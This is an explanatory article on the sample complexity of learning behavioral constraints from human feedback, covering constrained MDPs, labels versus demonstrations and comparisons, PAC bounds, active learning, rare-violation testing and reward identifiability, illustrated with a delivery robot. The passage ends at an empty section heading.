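# How Much Human Feedback Is Needed to Learn a Behavioral Constraint

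## What it means to learn a behavioral constraint

A behavioral constraint is a rule that forbids some actions or outcomes, or caps how often they may occur, whatever reward they bring. A robot may have to stay out of a region, and a language model may have to refuse a kind of request. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, by Kim, Swamy and colleagues, gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Engineers can write some constraints down directly, but many others depend on context and judgment, so a learning system has to infer them from human feedback. That feedback is expensive, particularly for AI systems that produce more work than people can check (the problem behind research on scalable oversight). How much feedback a learner needs depends partly on the kind of feedback and partly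 on how the learned rule will be used.

### A delivery robot with three routes

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a clinic. The short route cuts through a schoolyard and earns a reward of 10 because the parcel arrives soonest. The medium route earns 9 and the long route 7. A person wants the robot never to use the short route. The robot is given the three rewards but not the rule.

A state is the situation an agent is in, such as waiting at the depot gate, and an action is something it can do there, such as setting off along the medium route. The agent's policy gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state. The reward function r(s, a) and the cost function c(s, a) each assign a number to taking action a in state s. The agent tries to maximize reward, and the constraint limits cost. For the robot, entering the schoolyard has a cost of 1 and everything else has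 a cost of 0.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, puts these pieces together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The agent looks for the policy that

maximizes E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

E is the average over all randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 incurred ten steps into a trip counts as about 0.35. The budget is d. (Several authors write it as ε, but learning theory also uses that symbol for accuracy.) In ordinary safe reinforcement learning, the designer supplies both c and d. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) treats both as unknown, as they are for the robot.

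When costs are never negative, a budget of zero makes the constraint hard, meaning no violation is allowed, and a budget above zero makes it soft. If d = 0.05 for a single delivery, the robot may cross the schoolyard on one trip in twenty. The best policy uses the whole allowance, taking the short route 5% of the time and the medium route otherwise, which raises the average reward from 9 to 9.05. Because a soft constraint limits only the average cost, it allows actions whose cost is far above the budget if they are rare enough, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In this example, the cost of one crossing is twenty times the budget per trip.

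### Why a large penalty is not a constraint

Subtracting a penalty from the reward of the short route, instead of using a budget, may explain the person's choices but fail to enforce the constraint when rewards change. Suppose the person always sends the robot by the medium route, which has a reward of 9. A ban on the short route explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the short route's reward to 8.5. If roadworks then cut the medium route's reward to 8, the robot still takes the medium route under the ban, but under the penalty it takes the short route through the schoolyard, because 8.5 is higher than 8. Liu and colleagues give a general version of this example, which works for any penalty that only just accounts for the original behavior.

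A penalty larger than any reward difference the robot could meet would act as a ban, but the person's choice of 9 over 10 shows only that their objection to the schoolyard is worth more than 1 point. The learner must assume, or find out some other way, that no reward would justify breaking the rule.

Soft limits raise a different difficulty, because no penalty guarantees that the robot will cross at the budgeted rate of one time in twenty. With a penalty below 1, the robot always takes the short route, and above 1 it never does. At exactly 1 the two routes tie, so the penalty doesn't determine how often the robot crosses. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same kind of failure for a small optimization problem, where every penalty coefficient produces a solution that either violates the limit or goes further than it requires, at a heavy loss. They also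 tested a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%. None of 20 penalty coefficients met the target, but a method that takes the 70% as given and adjusts the coefficient during training met it in 15 of 20 settings. They grant that a finer search might have found a workable penalty, so this second result is about the work of tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues worry more about accountability. A developer who requires a language model to produce no unsafe replies, but trains it with a penalty, may end up with a few unsafe replies in exchange for a little helpfulness, without anyone having stated that trade. If the developer sets a budget for unsafe replies instead, someone can check whether the model meets it. Ramirez and colleagues do not want every preference turned into a constraint, because a penalty may describe the situation better where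 there is no clear threshold. Constraints and penalties also share a weakness, which is that good behavior on the training data does not guarantee good behavior on new data.

### Kinds of feedback

The most direct feedback is a label. The person marks the short route forbidden and the medium route allowed. A label can apply to a single action, part of a trip, or a whole trajectory, which is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. Labeling every state takes a lot of human effort, so *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) proposes showing the evaluator an entire trajectory, cutting it into segments, and asking whether each one is safe or unsafe.

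In a demonstration, the person steers the robot along the medium route and the learner tries to work out why they chose it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as a reference for optimal behavior, generally on the assumption that it is optimal by the person's own internal standard. The inference depends heavily on that assumption, because an optimal driver must have had some reason to pass up the short route, which was worth one point more. Inferring a reward function from such behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Inferring the constraint, usually with the rewards taken as known, is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL).

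Comparisons are easier for the person, who watches two trips and says which is better. They are so dominant in training language models that people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean learning from pairwise preferences, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. But a comparison doesn't show which trips are unacceptable. Someone who finds the medium route more acceptable than the long one, and the long one more acceptable than the short one, might want to forbid only the short route, or the long one as well. Li and colleagues therefore collect a safe-or-unsafe label for each trip as well as the preference between the two.

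A person can also step in while the robot is moving. A correction changes the trip, for instance by pushing the robot away from the schoolyard path, and a stop ends it. Stops are easy to give but hard to interpret. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) notes that a halted run has only one label, at the point where it ended, which doesn't directly show which earlier action led to the violation. If the person hits the switch at the schoolyard gate, thirty steps into the trip, the mistake may have been the first turn out of the depot.

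The person can initiate all of this, or the learner can choose what to ask, such as "May I use the long route?" The learner can also request particular demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) takes this approach, on the grounds that methods that use whatever demonstrations they receive may need many of them.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put most of these into one mathematical form. The person picks an option from some set, and the probability of each option rises exponentially with its intended reward. In a comparison, the set is the two trips on the screen. In an emergency stop, it is the trip the robot was about to finish and the trip so far followed by standing still. A demonstrator implicitly chooses among all the trips that were possible, but the learner has to guess which trips those were and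 can guess wrong. If the schoolyard gate was locked that morning, the medium route was the best one open, and the demonstration is no evidence of a rule.

### Identifiability and sample complexity

Each of the three routes may be allowed or forbidden, which makes eight possible rules. Suppose all three routes are open and a perfect demonstrator takes the medium one. The medium route must then be allowed and the short one forbidden, which eliminates six rules. The remaining two differ only in whether they allow the long route. A thousand more demonstrations from the same depot would not eliminate either one, because nobody who may use the medium route has a reason to take the long one. Three accurate labels, one for each route, would identify the rule.

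A rule is identifiable from a kind of feedback if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, and partially identifiable if several rules would fit that data equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) studies this for reward functions and adds a test of when the ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) the result someone wants to compute from R, such as an optimal policy. The data suffice if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. The test also applies to the robot's rule. The ambiguity is harmless for deliveries from this depot because both surviving candidates send the robot down the medium route.

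Demonstrations generally leave this kind of gap. Liu and colleagues call constraint inference ill-posed, and include a drawing in which three different forbidden regions each explain the same demonstrated path. A common remedy is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the behavior. For the robot, that means forbidding only the short route. This may well be right, but the preference for small constraints is an assumption that no demonstration from this depot supports.

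Sample complexity is the number of observations that suffices, or is necessary, for a stated accuracy and confidence. The usual form has two numbers: the learner must come within ε of the truth, except with probability δ. The allowance δ is there because any finite sample can be unlucky. Suppose an inspector wants to know how often the robot crosses the schoolyard, and reviews randomly chosen, independent deliveries with a yes or no for each. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, gives a sufficient number of reviews:

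n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 738 deliveries. Tightening δ to 0.01 raises it to 1,060, while halving ε instead raises it to 2,952. Extra accuracy takes many more deliveries than extra confidence because the number grows with the square of 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

Theorists of constraint inference have adapted this definition because demonstrations may not single out one rule. They instead estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward or cost function that would make the expert's behavior optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define accuracy for rewards by how closely the estimated set matches the true one. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do the same for costs, keeping only the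 smallest constraints that explain the expert's behavior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every cost function in the true set must have a counterpart within ε in the estimated set, and vice versa. A learner that meets this standard has an accurate set of candidates but may not know which one the person has in mind.

### Three targets

Whether an accurate list is good enough depends on the goal. The goal may be to recover the rule itself, to have the robot behave well in its training environment, or to have it behave well in new ones.

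Good behavior in the training environment takes the least feedback. One demonstration by a reliable driver is enough for the robot to copy the medium route, even if it never learns whether the long one is allowed. Yue and colleagues found the same thing in the grid-world experiments in *Provably Efficient Exploration*, where simulated agents inferred forbidden cells from an expert's behavior. The learned policies converged to the expert's performance, but on two of the four maps the inferred region never fully matched the true one. Some forbidden cells had no effect on which path was best, so the expert's choices gave no evidence about them.

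Recovering the rule means closing those gaps, which for the three routes takes one more label, on the long route. A real rule covers far more cases, and most of them may never come up near the depot.

How much feedback the robot needs in a new environment depends on how that environment differs from the old one. If the medium route closes, the robot needs to know whether the long route is allowed, and one label is enough to tell it. If the robot moves to another town with another schoolyard, it needs to know whether the person objected to the original schoolyard or to schoolyards in general. More feedback about the three original routes cannot resolve this, because both interpretations give the same labels for all three. Forbidding everything that nobody has demonstrated would be safe, but the robot would then stay in the depot whenever the medium route was closed.

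The choice between a penalty and a constraint also depends on the environment where it will be used. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one learner to infer a penalty and another to infer a constraint on four grid maps, then changed the rewards and made movement more random. The penalty learner converged faster in the original settings. In the changed settings, the penalty learner's policies entered forbidden cells, while the constraint learner's violations fell to zero. Their safety guarantee covers hard constraints in regions that are off limits in both environments. It does not extend to soft constraints, although the learned cost function still works better than the penalty when rewards change.

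### What counts as a sample

Sample complexities from different papers are rarely directly comparable because the papers define a sample differently. For Metelli and colleagues, a sample is a query at a state and action the learner chooses, which returns a next state and an expert action. In *Provably Efficient Exploration*, a sample is a step in the environment, also with an expert action, but the learner must first reach the state. Li and colleagues use pairs of trajectories, each pair with one preference and two safety labels. With stop feedback, a sample is a whole run with a single label.

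The choice of unit can change the reported number of samples by orders of magnitude. A hundred demonstrated trips of forty steps each count as 100 samples if the unit is a trajectory and 4,000 if it is a state-action pair, although the driver does the same work. Some samples also don't require a person's time. In the analysis by Metelli and colleagues, part of each query is used to learn how the environment behaves, which a simulator could supply without human involvement. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) counts calls to a model of the environment separately from calls to a model of the expert. The expert count is the relevant one for measuring human feedback, but many published bounds do not report it separately.

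## Labeling actions as allowed or forbidden

Yes-or-no labels are a good baseline for comparing other kinds of feedback. In the basic theory, each label covers one case, such as the robot entering a particular street. The theory assumes that every label is correct, that the true rule is among the learner's candidate rules, and that the cases are independent random draws from the situations the robot will meet.

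### A finite list of rules

Suppose a city has 20 zones, and a rule specifies whether each one is open or closed to the robot. There are 2²⁰ possible rules, or about a million. The learner collects n labels and adopts any rule that agrees with all of them. The error of a rule is the probability that it is wrong about a new random case. The goal is an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

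Take one bad rule, meaning one with an error above ε. The chance that it agrees with a random label is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it agrees with all n labels is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If H is the list of candidates, it contains at most |H| bad rules. The chance that at least one of them survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most |H|e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

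n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Schapire and Mittal (2013) state this as a theorem in the *COS 511* lecture notes, for any algorithm that always finds a rule consistent with its examples. For 2²⁰ rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(2²⁰) is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so the bound is (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.01, or 1,686 labels.

At an error of 1%, doubling the number of candidate rules adds only 69 labels. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin apply the bound to rules that combine yes-or-no features, such as "forbidden if school is in session and the gate is open". A rule can require a feature, require its absence or ignore it, so k features give 3ᵏ rules. For an error of 5% with 99% confidence, 10 features require 312 labels and 100 features require 2,290.

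Halving ε doubles the number of labels here, whereas it quadrupled the number of deliveries the inspector had to review to estimate how often the robot crossed the schoolyard. The difference is that a single mistake is enough to eliminate a candidate rule. (If some labels are wrong, it no longer is, and the number generally grows with 1/ε² again.)

An error of 1% may be far too high for a constraint. If only one case in 200 is forbidden, the rule "everything is allowed" has an error of 0.5% and meets the 1% target. ε has to be well below the frequency of forbidden cases, and at ε = 0.0001, choosing among the million rules takes about 169,000 labels.

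### Infinite sets of rules

The finite bound gives no information about a speed limit that could be any number between 0 and 10 km/h, because ln|H| is infinite. Learning theorists measure the flexibility of such a set of rules by its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number d for which rules in the set can label some d cases in all 2ᵈ possible ways. Speed limits have VC dimension 1, because some limit allows 4 km/h and another forbids it, but no limit forbids 4 km/h and allows 6. Rules that forbid one continuous band of speeds have VC dimension 2, because no single band can include 3 and 7 but leave out 5. The rules for the 20 zones have VC dimension 20.

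Blumer and colleagues showed in 1989 that a learner that adopts any rule consistent with its labels needs at most on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε labels, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026). Every learner needs at least on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labels in the worst case, according to *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022). Hanneke matched this lower bound in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) with a learner that trains on many subsets of the data and takes a majority vote.

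These formulas show how the number of labels grows, but they can greatly overestimate how many are needed. Hanneke's proof has a constant of 1,800, which for a speed limit with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 gives about 1.2 million labels, while a direct calculation gives 299. Suppose the robot sets its limit at the highest speed the evaluator has marked as allowed. It can then be wrong only about speeds between that one and the true limit. Those speeds make up more than 1% of cases only if no label fell in the 1% of cases just below the true limit. With n labels, the chance of that is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 299.

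All of this assumes that cases are drawn at random. If they can arrive in any order, including the least helpful one, the relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite for speed limits.

### Choosing which cases to label

Most of those 299 labels add almost no information. Once the evaluator has allowed 5 km/h, for example, the learner can infer that 3 km/h is allowed too. Binary search avoids such redundant questions. The learner asks about 5 km/h, then about 7.5 or 2.5 depending on the answer, and halves the remaining range each time. After seven answers the range is 10/128, or about 0.08 km/h, which is less than 1% of the original. If all speeds are equally common, the error is also below 1%. Reaching an error of 0.01% takes 14 chosen labels, compared with about 30,000 random ones. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi,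 2026) explains that, in general, random labeling takes on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε, while binary search takes on the order of log(1/ε).

Binary search also works when some speeds are more common than others. In *Activized Learning* (2011), the learner starts with m unlabeled cases and searches for the boundary among them. It needs log₂(m) + 1 labels to do as well as it would with labels for all m, so 10 chosen labels can replace 512 random ones. The robot can collect unlabeled cases by recording its trips, without any work from the evaluator.

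### Why the saving can vanish

Binary search needs few questions because each answer eliminates about half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose instead that the robot must keep off a street for one 15-minute period while a school lets out, but doesn't know which of the day's 96 periods it is. If the evaluator allows the 8:00 period, 95 candidates remain. In the worst case the robot has to ask 95 questions, regardless of their order.

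Wang and Dughmi use this kind of rule, an interval on a line, as their standard counterexample. If a very short interval could be in any of n positions, the learner needs on the order of n questions to find it. Reaching an error of 1/n therefore takes about n labels, so the exponential saving is lost. The VC dimension does not reflect this difficulty, since it is only 2 for intervals.

Straight boundaries in two dimensions can cause the same problem. Suppose the learner has a fixed stock of cases that all lie on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the one forbidden case could be anywhere in the stock. Dasgupta pointed out this contrast between one dimension and two in 2005, as *Active Learning* (2020) notes. If the learner may invent new cases, it can again achieve the logarithmic rate for straight lines, though not for intervals. But Wang and Dughmi say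 that researchers have often considered this approach impractical because invented cases can be unnatural or hard for a person to interpret.

Hanneke and Yang showed in 2015 that the star number determines whether the exponential saving is possible for a learner that chooses cases from a stock and gets correct answers. The star number is the size of the largest group of cases where, for each case, some candidate rule disagrees with a single reference rule on that case and on no other in the group. It is 2 for speed limits and infinite for intervals. A constraint that might have an isolated exception almost anywhere is therefore a bad candidate for binary search. Wrong labels also rule out an exponential saving in general, according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025).

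Sometimes a person can help more by volunteering an example than by answering questions. Suppose the street ban could last for any length of time. Once the evaluator names one forbidden moment, the robot can find the start and end of the ban with two binary searches. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) uses intervals to show that a person who supplies counterexamples can be exponentially more useful than one who only labels. This assumes the person can find a counterexample whenever there is one, which may be hard if violations are rare.

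### Checking for rare violations

Suppose an inspector reviews n random deliveries and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. So n clean checks give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the violation rate, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean deliveries, the inspector can rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million clean deliveries. At one minute per delivery, reviewing them would take one person 25 working years.

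A robot that is good enough may also fail this test. If its true rate is one in two million, 3 million checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one violation. A single violation raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the inspector needs more checks.

The limit holds only for deliveries like those in the sample. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) worry about inputs that almost never appear in training but become common later, especially when people look for them, as they do with "jailbreaks" that get around a model's safeguards.

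### Looking where violations are likely

Importance sampling reduces the number of checks by testing suspicious cases more often and then correcting for the imbalance. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in ordinary use, Q(x) its probability in the test, and v(x) equal 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Then

violation rate = E_P[ v(x) ] = E_Q[ v(x) · P(x)/Q(x) ],

where the subscript shows which probabilities the average uses. A violation that is 100 times as common in the test as in ordinary use counts for one hundredth.

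Suppose the robot can enter the schoolyard only when the gate is open, which happens on one delivery in 10,000. If the inspector runs 300 tests with the gate open and sees no violation, the rate in those conditions is below 1%, and the overall rate is below one in a million. That replaces 3 million checks with 300, but the inspector must know how often the gate is open and must be right that the robot has no other way in. If there is a gap in the fence, none of the 300 tests will reveal it. In general, Q must give every violating case some chance of appearing, and in practice that chance must be large enough for the test to find violations.

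Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with a method that fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to rare events. They tested both on small language models, using outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random samples, then gave each method 65,536 model calls. Both methods beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. The extrapolation method doesn't require finding an input that produces the output, but it assumes that the fitted distribution still holds far from the data. A program could check each output in these experiments, so the methods saved computation rather than human labels.

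Pinterest uses importance sampling to reduce the number of labels it needs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of each day's views that went to content that broke a given policy. Items with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to be selected for labeling, which a language model now does under human monitoring. The risk scores come from Pinterest's existing safety models and are never used as labels, and a small constant in the formula gives even low-scoring items some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues say that worse scores tend to widen the confidence interval rather than bias the estimate. But if the scores are very low for a whole category of violations, a typical sample may contain no examples of that category, and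 the interval, which is calculated from the sampled items, will be too narrow.

A search that only looks for violations, without tracking probabilities, can prove that a robot breaks the rule. If the search finds no violations, it doesn't put an upper limit on how often the robot breaks the rule unless we know how likely the search was to find one.

### Google's ad-policy labels

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google selects ads for experts to label when training models to detect unsafe ads. Its example is clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads in production traffic. A language model first labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign. The system then clusters each group separately, finds where clickbait and benign clusters overlap, and picks pairs of ads that are close together but have different labels.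 Experts judge these pairs. Google uses some of their labels to train the next version of the model and the rest to evaluate it, then repeats the process.

The experiments covered two tasks and two models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. The baseline models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. The other models trained on about 400 expert-labeled examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, with another 250 and 150 for evaluation. Two experts rated each example, which makes roughly 1,300 judgments for the easier task and 800 for the harder one, including those for evaluation.

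Krause and Chang measured success by Cohen's kappa, the agreement between two labelers beyond what chance would produce, scaled so that 1 is perfect agreement. The correction matters when violations are rare. Two people who each flag a random 5% of ads will agree on 90.5% of them, but their expected kappa is 0.

| Model and task | Kappa with experts, crowdsourced training | Kappa with experts, expert training | Kappa between experts |
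|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion, easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion, harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion, easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion, harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The smaller model did about as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000, and the larger model did much better. It is hard to tell how much of this came from choosing the cases, because the expert data also had better labels and about 40% violations instead of 5%, and there was no comparison with a few hundred randomly chosen expert labels. The selection method can also miss violations. If the first model labels every ad of some unusual kind as benign, and no clickbait cluster overlaps them, the experts will never see those ads. The forbidden 15 minutes posed the same problem, but here nobody knows how many such exceptions there are.

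Krause and Chang treat the agreement between experts as the upper limit for a model, because there may be no correct answer to learn where experts disagree. All the models stopped improving before they reached that limit, so expert disagreement doesn't explain the whole shortfall. But disagreement does limit where the method is useful. In Google's experience, labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably, and the experts on the harder task reached only 0.78. The crowdsourced labels agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one.

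## What unlimited feedback reveals about a reward

A label records a person's verdict on a case, while demonstrations and comparisons record only choices, from which the learner must infer a reward function. Usually many reward functions explain the same choices, and some of them will still fit no matter how many choices the person makes.

### The all-zero reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. They found that many do, a problem they called degeneracy. The reward function that gives 0 for everything always does. If every route earns 0, no route is better than another, so whichever route the person took was optimal.

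Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out Ng and Russell's condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state. P_π contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and P_a contains the same probabilities for action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each state onward. The inequality therefore means that taking action a once and then returning to the policy is never better than following the policy throughout. R = 0 satisfies it, because both sides are then 0. Doubling a solution or averaging two solutions gives another solution, so the possible rewards fill a continuous region.

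Amin and Singh argue that part of this ambiguity is only a matter of units. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, in any environment. A reward of zero in every state also fits the behavior in any number of experiments. Amin and Singh don't require the learner to detect when an agent has this reward, since an agent that is indifferent to everything may happen to behave just like one that isn't. The remaining ambiguity arises when two reward functions with different consequences both explain the behavior in one environment. Watching the agent in other environments can resolve it.

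A stronger assumption about the demonstrator also rules out the zero reward. Suppose the person takes each of their optimal routes at least some of the time. Under the zero reward all three routes are optimal, so a person who only ever takes the medium one can't have that reward. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constant-reward example has given the false impression that rewards are never identifiable. The example fails in maximum-entropy models, where an agent without preferences would act at random.

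### Potential shaping

Another ambiguity is harder to remove. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, with Φ = 0 where a trip ends. Potential shaping changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the robot can drive straight from the depot to the clinic or stop at a pharmacy on the way to collect a second parcel. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potential be −10 at the pharmacy and 0 at the depot and the clinic.

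| Step or trip | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to clinic | 5 | 5 |
| Depot to pharmacy | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7 |
| Pharmacy to clinic | 4 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Whole trip via the pharmacy | 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 | −7 + 0.9 × 14 = 5.6 |

The pharmacy trip beats the direct one by 0.6 under both reward functions. The two functions give the same difference between any two trips from the same starting state, whatever their length, because the potential of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once, and the discounting makes the two terms cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for both trips.

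Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. It is also the only transformation, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, that guarantees this without further knowledge of the environment. For rewards that depend on the state and action, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that behavior identifies them only up to shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

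A negative number in a learned reward function is not by itself evidence of a constraint. R′ gives −7 for entering the pharmacy, which someone looking for constraints could misread as an objection to going there. The person has no such objection, and the original reward for the same step is positive.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about a reward function remains after unlimited data of several kinds. Each data source sorts reward functions into groups whose members would produce identical data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the functions within each group lead to the same result. If each of one source's groups fits inside one of another's, the first source gives at least as much information. Processing the data cannot split a group, so anything the learner computes from the data is at least as ambiguous as the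 data.

They describe each group by the changes to a reward function that leave the data unchanged. Besides shaping, one important change is redistribution. If an action can lead to several next states, the reward for reaching one can rise while the reward for reaching another falls, as long as the average stays the same. A robot that lands on the pavement half the time and on the grass half the time behaves the same way whether the two rewards are 1 and 1 or 5 and −3.

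The results depend on how the person chooses. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's long-run reward minus that of the best action, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator follows a similar formula but also values randomness in their own present and future choices. In a noiseless comparison, the person always prefers the trip with more reward. In a noisy one, they prefer trip 1 to trip 2 with probability

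p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where G is a trip's total discounted reward. This is the Bradley-Terry model. A fragment is any part of a trip, including a single step or no step at all.

| Feedback | What unlimited data leave open | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
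| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trips | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards for steps the robot can never reach | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Scale and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and zeros at zero | Not always |
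| Noiseless comparisons of full trips | Scale, plus everything that noisy comparisons of full trips leave open; sometimes more | Not always |

An optimal demonstrator reveals little about the options they reject. If a person always takes the medium route, which has a reward of 9, the short route might be worth −100 and the long one 8, or the reverse. A Boltzmann-rational person would sometimes take the other routes, and we could infer how bad each one is from how often they took it.

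Assuming unlimited feedback is generous, however, because a person's behavior shows the strength of an objection only through lapses, which become rarer as the objection gets stronger. With β = 1, a person who values the short route at 10 less than the medium one takes the short route once for every 22,000 times they take the medium one. Someone who treats the schoolyard as absolutely forbidden never enters it, and no finite reward in this model reproduces that behavior.

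### Why noisy comparisons can reveal more

A person who makes mistakes can teach the learner more than one who doesn't, because the learner can use the rate of mistakes to infer how far apart the trips are in reward. It can learn only their order from noiseless comparisons.

Suppose the person ranks the short route above the medium one and the medium above the long one, leaving aside any ban on the schoolyard. The routes' rewards might be 10, 9 and 7, or 10, 8 and 7. A new route then opens across a railway. Half the time the barrier is up and the trip is as good as the short route, and otherwise it is as bad as the long one. Its average reward is 8.5, so the robot should prefer the medium route if the medium route is worth 9, and the railway route if the medium route is worth 8. Noiseless comparisons of completed trips can never distinguish these two cases.

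Noisy choices can show whether the medium route is worth 8 or 9. With β = 1, the person chooses the better of two trips 73% of the time when their values differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. If the medium route is worth 9, the person chooses short over medium 73% of the time and medium over long 88% of the time. If it is worth 8, the percentages are reversed.

Fragments reveal even more because the learner can compare a single step with an empty fragment, which has a reward of 0. Rearranging the formula then gives the reward of the step directly:

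R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p)).

If the person prefers the step to nothing 88% of the time and β = 1, its reward is about 2. Noisy comparisons of fragments therefore determine every reward except those of steps that cannot happen, though only up to a common scale if β is unknown. But this result relies on asking whether the person would rather see a step or no step, which is an unusual question. If all the clips have the same number of steps, adding 5 to every step's reward changes both clips' totals equally and doesn't affect the comparisons, so the learner can't tell whether the robot should finish a trip early or prolong it.

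Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose the person instead presses the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the trips are. Their mistakes then contain no information about how much better one trip is than another. A learner that assumes Bradley-Terry with β = 1 would place the short route 2.2 above the medium one and the medium route 2.2 above the long one. It would then expect the person to choose short over long 98.8% of the time, but the rate in the data would be 90%, so someone could at least notice that the model was wrong.

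The measured strength of a strong objection also depends heavily on the form of the noise. Suppose the person prefers the medium route to a muddy path 99% of the time, and to the schoolyard 99.99% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the schoolyard is twice as far below the medium route in reward as the muddy path is. If the noise follows a normal distribution, it is only 1.6 times as far below. The learner also needs many thousands of comparisons to distinguish 99.99% from 99.9%.

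Another assumption concerns what people compare. They may add up the rewards in a clip or judge how far the robot fell short of the best it could have done, which is called regret. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), the regret model has better identifiability properties than the model based on summed rewards.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

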